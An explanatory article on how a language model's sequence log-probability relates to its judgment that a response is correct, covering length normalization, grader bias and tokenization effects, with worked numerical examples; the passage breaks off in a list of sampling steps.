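# What a Language Model's Sequence Likelihood Reveals About Its Endorsement of a Response

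## What a sequence likelihood measures, and what endorsement means here

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and they write a reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from those probabilities. The model can also assign a probability to any given reply, including one it never wrote. If it gives one answer a probability of 57% and another 5%, it seems to favour the first, and perhaps to believe it. Whether these probabilities reveal an opinion depends on what they measure and what counts as an opinion.

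### From tokens to a probability

Models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

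Write x for the prompt and y for a response made of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The product rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole response:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the sequence likelihood, where y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. The factorization is exact because any joint probability can be factored this way.

An example shows what goes into the product. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, discuss a question that asks for the name of a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right. Suppose a model splits the first into two tokens and the second into four, with these (invented) probabilities:

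| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of natural logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heart attack | 0.60 × 0.95 | 0.57 | −0.51 − 0.05 = −0.56 |
| myocardial infarction | 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 | 0.047 | −3.00 − 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.01 = −3.06 |

The first answer comes out about twelve times as likely as the second. Nearly all of that gap arises at the first token, where the model "chooses" between an everyday term and a medical one; after "my", the rest of "myocardial infarction" follows almost automatically. Nothing in the gap concerns medicine. (Strictly, these are the probabilities that the response begins with those words. To get the probability that it also ends there, one multiplies in the probability of the token that marks the end of a response.)

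Researchers nearly always work with log-probabilities, because the product of many probabilities can be too small for a computer's ordinary number format. If each token in a 2,000-token response has a probability of 0.5, the response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰², but its log-probability is about −1,386. Taking logs turns the product into a sum and keeps responses in the same order. The sum falls with each added token, so many studies divide it by length.

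### Scoring a response the model did not write

Scoring a response requires no sampling. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their evaluation library does it. The library joins the prompt and response into one sequence of tokens, leaves off the last token, and runs the model once. The model outputs probabilities for the next token at every position, so one run is enough to get the probability of each token in the response. The library then adds up the logs of these probabilities.

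This procedure can score any string, including a textbook answer, another model's answer or gibberish. It requires access to the log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces hide. This is one reason research on the subject relies on models with public weights.

A standard use of the procedure is the multiple-choice test. The tester scores each option as a continuation of the question and records the most likely one as the model's answer. This treats the option most likely to follow the question as the one the model would say is right.

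### What training asks of the number

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model sees the start of a document (a book, some code, a forum thread) and has to predict what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the usual name, base model, for a model that has gone through this stage and no other. Pre-training minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy:

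$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[-\log q(z)\right]$$

The loss is the average, over texts z drawn from the training distribution D, of minus the log of the probability that the model q gives z. It falls as the model shifts probability toward text that occurs, and it reaches its minimum when q and D are identical. Kalai and colleagues describe this as density estimation, the statistical problem of recovering a distribution from samples. The formula accounts for which texts occur and how often, but it has no term for whether a text is true or whether anyone approves of it.

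Base models can still learn a great deal about truth this way. Predicting the next line of a worked multiplication requires arithmetic, as Marks and colleagues point out, and predicting a forum thread requires some representation of what each poster believes. But a good predictor needs to represent a flat-earther's beliefs as much as an astronomer's, and it should give either set of beliefs high probability when the writer is likely to hold them.

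Most models in everyday use are post-trained, meaning trained further to follow instructions or satisfy preferences. Olmo 3, the open model family in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), is a useful example because its developers released the intermediate versions. They trained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens of text, then applied up to three more stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimization on pairs of a better and a worse response, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs.

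Fine-tuning on examples still minimizes cross-entropy, but on a hand-picked set of texts. The reward stage is a bigger change because it grades single outputs, and expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model of text about coin tosses should match how often people write "heads", which need not be 70%. A model that has to predict the next toss and is rewarded for accuracy should put probability 1 on "heads". Both models are working correctly, but neither token probability equals the chance of heads. Wagner and Abend argue that to get the 70%, one should ask the model to state the odds in its answer.

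Rewards often encode what human raters prefer, so a post-trained model's likelihoods reflect some approval. Measurements are needed to determine how large this effect is and whether it overwhelms the older influences.

### What counts as endorsement

Endorsement means the model's judgment that a response shown to it is right or good. This defines endorsement by behaviour, and there are several ways to elicit that behaviour.

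The most common is a yes/no verdict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the model a question and a proposed answer, and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability of the "True" option is P(True). Rodriguez and colleagues read off "Yes" and "No" instead, adding together variants such as "yes" and "YES", and convert the result to log-odds:

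$$s_V(x, y) = \log \frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{No} \mid x, y)}$$

This is the validator score. The generator score is the log-probability log p(y | x) that the model assigns to the response when prompted to produce an answer. Both scores come from the same model under different prompts, as in *RankAlign* (2025), an earlier method for aligning the two.

A rating works similarly. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) describes a scale of seven confidence levels, from "Very low" to "Very high". It maps each level to a number between −1 and 1 and weights that number by the probability of the words for that level. One can also show the model several responses labeled with letters and see which letter gets the most probability.

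So a verdict is itself a token probability, and the model computes the probability of "Yes" the same way it computes the probability of "heart". The difference is that it is predicting a single word about the response instead of the response itself. This matters a lot for comparisons, because every candidate is scored on the same word and a long or unusual answer isn't directly penalized. If the model in the example puts 0.97 on "Yes" and 0.03 on "No" for both names of the heart condition, both have a validator score of about 3.5, while their generator scores remain 2.5 apart. Verdicts can still be biased, since a model may favor "Yes" or option (A) regardless of what it is judging.

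Likelihoods also differ from verdicts in that the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. Rodriguez and colleagues use the example of a request to name a noble gas, which has seven right answers, not counting alternative spellings. The probabilities of those seven answers can average at most one seventh. Verdicts on separate answers don't share a total, so a perfect judge would give "Yes" a probability of nearly 1 for both helium and oganesson.

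Whose judgment a model's answer reflects depends on how the model was trained. A base model that completes "Is this answer correct?" with "Yes" is predicting what the document says next, and the document's author may be unreliable. In a post-trained model, the reply belongs to the Assistant, the character whose lines the model has learned to produce. Marks and colleagues find it reasonable to attribute beliefs to that character and much riskier to attribute them to the underlying network. The behavioural definition works under either view, but a base model's answer should be trusted less.

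### What endorsement is not

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model can endorse a wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. Ribeiro and Devanbu use test cases to judge whether a program is correct.

Quality as people rate it differs from both likelihood and endorsement. Raters respond to tone and presentation, and they make mistakes. It takes evidence to conclude that people like the likelier response, and separate evidence to conclude that the model judges the response people like to be good. Both conclusions are easy to assume because post-training often relies on a reward model that imitates human ratings.

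Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's internal activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) treats a probe that predicts correctness as a score separate from both the answer's likelihood and P(True). It calls the probe internal and the other two external, because only the probe uses the model's intermediate computations. Since the probe is trained on answers labelled right or wrong, its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but does not show whether the model uses that information when it answers or judges.

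All of these can differ for the same sentence. Suppose a base model has to continue a page of folklore that breaks off after "If you smash a mirror, you will have". A good model of text would give "seven years of bad luck" a high probability there, even though the claim is false. If asked directly whether broken mirrors cause bad luck, the same model might well put most of its probability on "No", and a probe might classify the sentence as false. A human rater could enjoy the sentence in a story but mark it down in an answer.

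Lin and colleagues call a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution an imitative falsehood. They contrast it with an arithmetic error by GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), which answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A closer fit to the training text should correct the arithmetic error, but it should make the model more likely to say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, because the text contains that falsehood.

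### How to measure agreement

To test whether likelihood tracks correctness or endorsement, one needs a measure of agreement, and the common ones reward different things.

Correlation compares two lists of scores and runs from −1 to 1. For example, suppose four answers have log-probabilities of −1, −2, −3 and −10 and validator scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Spearman's correlation is 1 because it compares only the rankings, which match. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the outlier at −10 lowers it to 0.89. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) uses both, but for Pearson it first sorts responses into ten bins by log-probability and averages within each bin. Averaging hides the scatter of individual responses, so many of them can depart from the trend even when the binned correlation is near 1.

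AUROC measures how well a score separates correct responses from incorrect ones, based only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one. If three correct responses score −2, −4 and −6 and two incorrect ones score −3 and −7, the correct response scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

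Calibration measures how closely a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues borrow an analogy from the statistician Philip Dawid: when a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. If a calibrated model assigns 70% to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. A calibrated model can still be useless for picking answers. If it is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% to every answer, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. A model that assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Any claim about calibration must also specify which frequencies the probabilities should match, because a base model's probabilities can closely match how often statements appear in text and still be far from how often they are true.

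All these measures depend heavily on which responses one compares. A between-question comparison uses responses to different prompts, while a within-question comparison uses different responses to the same prompt. Zenn and Geiping call the corresponding correlations "within-dataset" and "within-sample", which invites confusion. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose an easy question has nine right responses and one wrong one, and a hard question has nine wrong and one right. Every response to the easy question is likelier than every response to the hard one, but the wrong response is the likeliest for the easy question, and the right response is the least likely for the hard one. The AUROC across all twenty responses is 0.81, because the right response is likelier in 81 of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong response. Within each question, the AUROC is 0. The pooled figure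 reflects the difference in difficulty between the questions, and it would mislead anyone who used likelihood to choose an answer to either one.

Endorsing one answer over another means choosing among responses to the same prompt, so comparing responses within a question is the harder and more relevant test. The test is whether, after controlling for length, tokenization and how common the wording is, the more likely of two responses tends to be the one the model judges correct when asked, and whether it tends to be correct.

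## How length changes the score

Length is the easiest of these influences to see, because it enters through plain arithmetic, before any question of what the model knows.

### Why longer responses score lower

The summed log-probability falls with each added token because a probability below 1 has a negative logarithm. Compare two (invented) answers to the same question:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
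| --- | --- | --- |
| Length in tokens | 5 | 50 |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Typical probability of a token | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Summed log-probability | −2.5 | −10 |

The sum ranks the short answer first by 7.5, which makes that exact answer about 1,800 times as likely as the long one. The average ranks the long answer first because its typical token is easier to predict. The arithmetic is no reason to think either ranking is closer to the model's opinion.

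The sum of the token log-probabilities is the correct log-probability of the whole response. There are vastly more possible 50-token answers than 5-token answers, and many of them differ only in phrasing, so each gets a tiny share of the total probability. But the sum is misleading as a measure of quality, because adding a correct explanation to a correct answer can easily lower the log-probability by 10 points without making the answer worse.

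A longer text is guaranteed to be less likely than a shorter one only when it continues the shorter one. If the score includes the end marker, a short reply can score lower than a longer one, because a chat model that normally replies in sentences may give a low probability to stopping after one word. If it stops after "Paris" only 1% of the time, including the end marker lowers the one-word reply's log-likelihood by 4.6 (using natural logs). Multiple-choice scoring usually leaves out the end marker, so its probability can't offset the penalty on long options.

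### Dividing by length

Researchers first ran into this problem in machine translation, where programs search for the most probable translation of a sentence. The usual method, beam search, extends several partial translations word by word and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The wider the beam, the more it keeps. According to the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), translation models tend to prefer short sentences, and a wider beam is better at finding them, so a more thorough search could give a worse translation. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Murray and Chiang found that with very wide beams the output shrank to a fraction of the correct length. Either dividing each score by length or adding a fixed reward for every word recovered most of the lost quality.

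Accounts of where the division came from differ. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) credits RNNSearch, a translation model from 2014, while the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites work from 2013. In its basic form, length normalization is the average log-probability per token:

$$s_{\text{token}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid x)$$

Raising e to the power of the mean token log-probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to measure how strongly a model favours an answer.

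Division by length can also be partial. A general version divides by a power of the length:

$$s_{\alpha}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{T^{\alpha}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives the sum, and 1 gives the average. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes first trying plain division, then replacing the divisor with (5 + T)^α / (5 + 1)^α, which grows more slowly for short outputs. The two answers in the table tie when α is about 0.60 under the plain power and about 0.81 under Google's version. The short answer wins below those values, and the long one wins above them.

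Developers of translation systems can choose the exponent α by checking which value gives output closest to human translations. Google's English–French system rose from 30.3 to 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, although that gain also reflects a second term that penalizes leaving source words untranslated. Someone who wants to know which answer a model endorses has no such reference to tune against, so they have to choose α another way.

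There is also the question of what to count. Writing C for the number of characters in a response and B for the number of bytes, the alternatives to tokens are:

$$s_{\text{char}}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{C}, \qquad s_{\text{byte}}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{B}$$

A byte is a unit of computer storage: an unaccented English letter takes one and a Chinese character usually takes three. *Multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group EleutherAI, explains why the group's widely used evaluation library divides a response's score by the response's length in bytes. Two models could give every string the same likelihood but split text into different tokens, and their per-token scores would then differ only because of the split. The library reports accuracy from the raw sum as "acc" and from the byte-normalized score as "acc_norm". GPT-3's developers used the per-token average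 for most of their tests, so published multiple-choice results don't all rest on the same score.

"Heart attack" scores higher than "myocardial infarction" with each of these divisors. The scores are −0.28 and −0.77 per token, and −0.047 and −0.146 per character. Dividing by length can't correct for how common a term is.

The practical effect of the choice of normalization is less clear than the formulas suggest. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring setups on 26 small base models and 80 tasks in four European languages. They looked for setups whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Among pairs of setups that differed only in normalization, character normalization won 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage. They also found two setups that ranked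 six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, but those setups differed in five choices at once, so the reversal can't be attributed to normalization alone. They acknowledge that a signal can be steady during training without being valid.

### Why the average can favour long responses

Dividing by length treats every token as if it cost about the same. In real text, a few tokens carry most of the uncertainty. The first token of a phrase chooses among many directions the text could take, and the next few often just complete the choice. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −a and every later token has −b, with a larger than b. Then:

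$$\frac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid x) = -b - \frac{a-b}{T}$$

The average rises toward −b as the response gets longer, because the first token's low log-probability has less weight in it. With a = 6 and b = 0.4, the average is −1.1 for 8 tokens and −0.49 for 64, though the extra tokens contain no evidence that the response is right.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that this effect distorts the selection of training data. Developers often train a model on worked solutions written by stronger models. Some keep only the solutions to which the model being trained gives the highest average log-probability, on the theory that these suit it best. Wang and colleagues collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four strong models. They scored the solutions with a small base model and kept the top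 five per problem. The selected solutions had markedly longer reasoning steps than the rejected ones.

Their examples show why. An eight-token step, "But again, only some cases are covered", has an average log-probability of −2.15 per token, and its first token alone has −6.69. A 67-token step that also begins "But again" averages −0.41, although its first token has −5.48. Leaving the first token out of both steps moves the averages to about −1.51 and −0.33, which closes only a third of the gap. The short step's second token is also improbable, at −4.38, and few tokens follow it to bring the average back up.

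Total length mattered much less than step length, and the same mechanism explains this. A solution made of many short steps is long, but each step brings another improbable opening. If Z is the share of tokens that open a step, the average for the whole solution is exactly:

$$s_{\text{token}} = Z\,s_{\text{first}} + (1-Z)\,s_{\text{rest}}$$

where s_first is the average log-probability of the opening tokens and s_rest is the average of the others. Longer steps make Z smaller, and that raises the score even if both averages stay put.

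Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One drops the opening tokens and averages the rest. The other uses a regression to estimate how the score changes with Z, then subtracts that part. They then trained models on the solutions each method selected. One 4-billion-parameter base model had an average benchmark score of 31.4 when trained on solutions selected by the plain average, 44.6 when the opening tokens were dropped and 47.5 with the regression. Some of these large gains may come from variety, because the uncorrected methods tended to pick solutions from a single source model, while the corrected ones drew more evenly on all four. The gains therefore don't show that the corrected score is a better measure of quality.

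The effect is starker with short labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to sort questions into ten topics by scoring each topic's name. The model chose the one-token names "Health" and "Sports" far too often when names were scored by raw probability, and "Business & Finance" too often when they were scored by the per-token average, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

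The 2015 captioning paper *Guiding Long-Short Term Memory for Image Caption Generation* already noted that dividing by length penalizes short sentences, and one of its alternatives sets a minimum for the divisor. But the average remained the standard remedy, and *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that it often over-corrects on multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing a bias toward short answers with a bias toward long ones. The size of each score's error depends on the spread of answer lengths in the benchmark, so a divisor that works on one test can fail on another.

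### Estimating the effect of length

Testers can avoid the problem if they write the options themselves. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) uses options with the same format and number of tokens, such as "16-bit". Most questions don't allow this, because the responses already exist and their lengths differ.

Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, makes the assumption about length explicit. It computes each candidate's posterior probability under a stated prior over answer lengths. In the simplest version of this idea, a weight π that depends only on length multiplies each candidate's likelihood, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

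$$P(y_i) = \frac{\pi(T_i)\,p(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(T_j)\,p(y_j \mid x)}$$

With equal weights, the 5-token answer from the table gets 99.9% and the 50-token answer gets almost nothing. For the two to come out equal, the prior has to favour the longer length by 1,800 to 1, which a weight that grows by 18% per token achieves. Such a weight adds the same amount to the log-probability for every token, so it is equivalent to the translators' word reward. Translators also used explicit length priors. *Tree-to-Sequence Attentional Neural Machine Translation* (2016) adds the log-probability of the output's length given the length of the source sentence, after dividing by length had failed to help with English-to-Japanese translation.

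Bayesian accuracy removes linear effects of length and requires no extra runs of the model. Oostermeijer found that it had less length bias than either the sum or the average, across benchmarks and with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. A score without length bias can still reflect common wording, so removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the top-scoring answer more likely to be the one the model would endorse.

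Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tackle both problems for classification. Their method, normalized contextual calibration, takes the geometric mean for each label and divides it by the same quantity under a prompt with no content. (They average over five such prompts, including an empty string and "Lorem ipsum".) With a single empty prompt x₀, the logarithm of the result is:

$$s_{\text{NCC}}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_0)}{T}$$

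This is the average amount by which the actual input raises the log-probability of each token. "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &" with or without an input, so it now adds almost nothing to the numerator. The subtraction is a form of frequency correction. Long labels have more tokens over which a difference can build up, and the division keeps them from dominating.

They tested the method on eight classification datasets with five worked examples in the prompt, and measured macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

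| Score | Average macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Raw probability | 54.2 |
| Average per token | 54.7 |
| Raw probability divided by its value under an empty prompt | 15.4 |
| Normalized contextual calibration | 63.5 |

Length normalization alone improved results by half a point. Dividing by the empty-prompt probability without normalizing made them much worse, because it shifted predictions toward long labels. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, with the biggest gains on datasets that have many long labels. On two datasets with only four or five classes, the combination did worse than the raw probability (78.0 against 83.8 on news topics), apparently because the worked examples had already shown the model every label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against using the method on full sentences, which include most of the responses one would want to ask a chat model about,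 because they expect it to penalize fluent text.

For longer outputs, one can measure the effect of length and take it out. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, do this for uncertainty scores, which run opposite to confidence. Minus the summed log-probability is one such score. Another is perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability. The procedure goes as follows:

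1. Run the model on a set of prompts. For each output, record its length T and its uncertainty u.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length: û(T) = αT + β.
3. For each new output, subtract the line's prediction. The corrected score is u − û(T), the amount by which the output is more uncertain than is typical for its length.
4. If quality itself varies with length, fit a second line to graded outputs, q̂(T) = δT + γ, and subtract that too. The score becomes u − û(T) − q̂(T), so lengths that tend to go with good answers get a lower uncertainty.

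Suppose the first line is û = 0.2T + 1. A 10-token output with an uncertainty of 4 is 1 above the line, and a 40-token output with an uncertainty of 7 is 2 below it. The raw scores make the longer output look less reliable, and the corrected scores reverse that.

The measurements confirm that length biases the sum and the average in opposite directions. On German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, with lengths rescaled to run from 0 to 1, uncertainty from the summed log-probability had a slope of 0.45 against length. Perplexity, which is based on the average, had a slope of −0.14. The correction changed these slopes to 0.00 and −0.06.

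To test whether the corrected scores were more useful, Vashurin and colleagues discarded outputs in order of uncertainty and tracked the average quality of the rest. Their measure is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding the worst outputs first. On one set of Russian-to-English translations, the best score for Llama rose from 0.45 to 0.59. Other gains were small, and there was no gain for Llama on news summaries or for several model and metric combinations on Finnish-to-English translation. Methods that compare the wording of several sampled answers also gained little, as expected, since they already depended least on length.

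Each prompt in these tests contributed one output, so the line was fitted across different questions. The slope could be quite different among answers to the same question, so a correction used to choose between such answers should be fitted to data with several answers per question.

### When the grader depends on length too

The grading method can make a correction look useful or useless. AUROC needs a right-or-wrong label for every response, and researchers with thousands of responses usually use a program to label them. Many such programs count the words that a response and a reference answer have in common. ROUGE-L is a common example, and its F1 version combines the fraction of the response's words that match the reference with the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the response.

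If the reference answer is "Paris", the response "Paris" gets a word-overlap score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is just as correct but gets 0.29, because only one of its six words matches. Studies often count anything below 0.5 as wrong. If the model also gives the longer response a lower likelihood, the lower likelihood looks like a sign of error, even though both numbers fell because the response was longer.

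*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how much grading errors can distort comparisons of confidence methods, beginning with a mathematical argument. If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, AUROC becomes noisier and drifts toward 0.5, but no method gets an unfair advantage. If the mistakes correlate with the score, some methods look better or worse than they are, and collecting more data doesn't help.

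They then tested eight confidence methods on four question-answering datasets and four models, changing only the grader. Of the seven graders, some relied on shared words, some on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, and some on another language model's judgment. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader, and raw sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most. Santilli and colleagues included response length, which uses no model probabilities, as a confidence score. It competed with real methods under the word-overlap and similarity graders but came last when a language model was the judge.

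Four annotators each labelled 450 responses, which helped show which graders were reliable. Graders based on language models matched the human labels best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words in the response. This version avoids the length problem, but it gives full marks to a response that lists several wrong answers next to the right one. Many of the other graders matched the labels poorly, partly because the best cut-off between right and wrong varied from task to task.

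So a reported link between likelihood and correctness means little unless we know who or what graded the answers. A language model judge is the better choice for length, but if the same model supplies both the confidence score and the grades, its errors in the two may be correlated, which would again make the score look better than it is. These experiments also covered only short factual questions with a single answer. For essays and summaries, even people have trouble agreeing on what counts as correct.

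### When length is evidence

Removing every effect of length from the score would be a mistake, because in some tasks length carries information about quality. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to grade-school math problems were less often right. Harder problems need more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. They also found that the quality of news summaries rose slightly with length, probably because a longer summary can cover more of the story. Translation quality barely changed with length, which makes sense because the source sentence largely determines how long a translation should be.

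On mathematics, correcting the summed log-probability for length brought no improvement on average, while correcting perplexity improved its score by 0.09. The sum already penalizes long solutions, and this bias happened to help because long solutions were in fact worse.

Whether length should count also depends on what the reader wants to know. If each claim in a response has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a response with 10 claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and one with 50 claims has only a 36% chance. A reader who needs every claim to be true should therefore trust the longer response less, but one who cares about the error rate has no reason to, because the expected rate is 2% for both. Similarly, *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that the density of errors marked by human annotators stays about the same as translations get longer, so the total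 number of errors grows.

Length can raise people's ratings of a response's quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, splits a language model judge's preferences into desirability and the amount of information. Desirability includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, while the amount of information does. A judge may prefer the longer of two responses because of padding or because it has content that the shorter one lacks.

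This matters for endorsement because a model's choices can depend on length even when the likelihood of the response plays no part. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave models a photograph and four labelled descriptions, and asked which description fitted. Choosing a label takes the same effort whether the description is long or short. On photographs of birds, with the species names left out of the descriptions, GPT-4o (a 2024 model from OpenAI) got these results:

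| Correct description | Wrong descriptions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long | Long | 71% |
| Short | Short | 63% |
| Short | Long | 45% |
| Long | Short | 93% |

The long descriptions mentioned more visible features, so they gave the model more to check against the photograph. The first two rows suggest that this extra detail added about 8 points when all the options had it. The third row is much harder to explain that way, because more detail in a wrong description should make it easier to rule out. The model seems to have treated length itself as a sign of a good answer.

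Length could easily mislead a researcher who compares likelihoods with choices like these. The summed log-probability favours short options and the model's choice favours long ones, so length makes the two disagree more. Switching to the per-token average, which can also favour long options, might improve the agreement without any change in the model's knowledge of birds. Santilli and colleagues' argument applies here, with the model's choice in place of the grader. The safest response is to check agreement among options of similar length before attributing it to the model's judgment.

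## How tokenization changes the score

Every score discussed so far depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer determines how many tokens a response has and which of the many token sequences that spell the same text the model scores.

### One string, many tokenizations

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single bytes, repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and stops at a chosen vocabulary size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a string always gets the same tokenization, called its canonical tokenization. But the smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, so other, non-canonical token sequences spell the same string. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the vocabulary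 of Meta's Llama 2, the word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations and the paper's own abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷.

The usual score is the probability of the canonical sequence alone. The probability of the string s itself, called its marginal probability, is the sum over every token sequence v that spells it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{v \,\to\, s} p(v \mid x)$$

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, which gives "cab" four tokenizations. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

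| Tokenization | Token probabilities | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cab | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ca, b | 0.004 × 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| c, ab | 0.003 × 0.02 | 0.00006 |
| c, a, b | 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.04 | 0.000012 |

The marginal probability is about 0.0203. Scoring only the canonical sequence misses 1.3% of it and puts the log-probability too low by about 0.014.

Listing every tokenization works for a short word but quickly becomes impractical for longer text. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also solve every counting problem in the class #P. One such problem is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Their proof converts any such formula into a string and a model, chosen so that the count can be read from the string's marginal probability. No fast method for these counting problems is known. The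 sum is hard to compute because each token's probability depends on how all the preceding text was split into tokens. If it depended only on the previous token, a program could reuse partial sums and finish quickly. The proof concerns the worst case, so good estimates may still be possible for ordinary text.

### How much probability the usual score misses

The standard estimate is importance sampling. One draws K tokenizations from some convenient distribution q and averages:

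$$p(s \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(v_k \mid x)}{q(v_k)}$$

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some tokenizations more often than others. If q were exactly proportional to the probabilities of the tokenizations of "cab", it would assign 98.7% to the canonical one, and dividing that tokenization's probability, 0.02, by 0.987 would give the full sum. In practice q only approximates those proportions, so the estimate varies from draw to draw.

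Chirkova and colleagues built q from the model itself. Their program moves through the text roughly word by word, scores up to 128 tokenizations of each word, and draws one according to the model's probabilities. They drew 30 tokenizations for each passage of about 800 tokens, using GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) and the multilingual model BLOOM. In most cases the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.5%:

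| Text | Model | Change in log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% |
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% |
| Tweets | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Speech transcripts | GPT-2 | 1.99% |

Long, rare words seem to cause the larger gaps. For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, the program drew the canonical tokenization more than 99.9% of the time. For words like "temnospondyls", it did so less than half the time.

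A small percentage error in a large log-likelihood can still change the probability by a noticeable factor. At GPT-2's average rates, the usual score understates the probability of 100 characters of Wikipedia by a factor of 1.4, and of 100 characters of tweets by a factor of 8. Much of this error should cancel when one compares two similarly worded answers, because both scores are too low by a similar amount.

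The error from scoring only the canonical tokenization doesn't cancel when just one answer contains a word whose probability is spread across several tokenizations. Gemma, an open model from Google, gives the canonical tokenization of "tongueless" (tong, uel, ess) 47% of the word's probability, less than the 52% it gives to "tongue, less". Geh and colleagues also found a string, "Hypnopaturist", whose canonical tokenization holds 0.04% of its probability. The usual score for that string is too low by 7.8 nats (natural-log units), three times the gap between the two names for a heart attack in the first section.

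Later work suggests that some estimates of the missing probability are themselves too low. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, avoid drawing tokenizations from the model, which requires slow token-by-token generation. They had noticed that most of the non-canonical probability belongs to near misses, such as the canonical sequence with one token split in two. Their method goes as follows:

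1. List all the sequences that differ from the canonical one by a single split.
2. Add random tokenizations below a maximum length, without repeats.
3. Have the model score every sequence on the list, and add up the probabilities.

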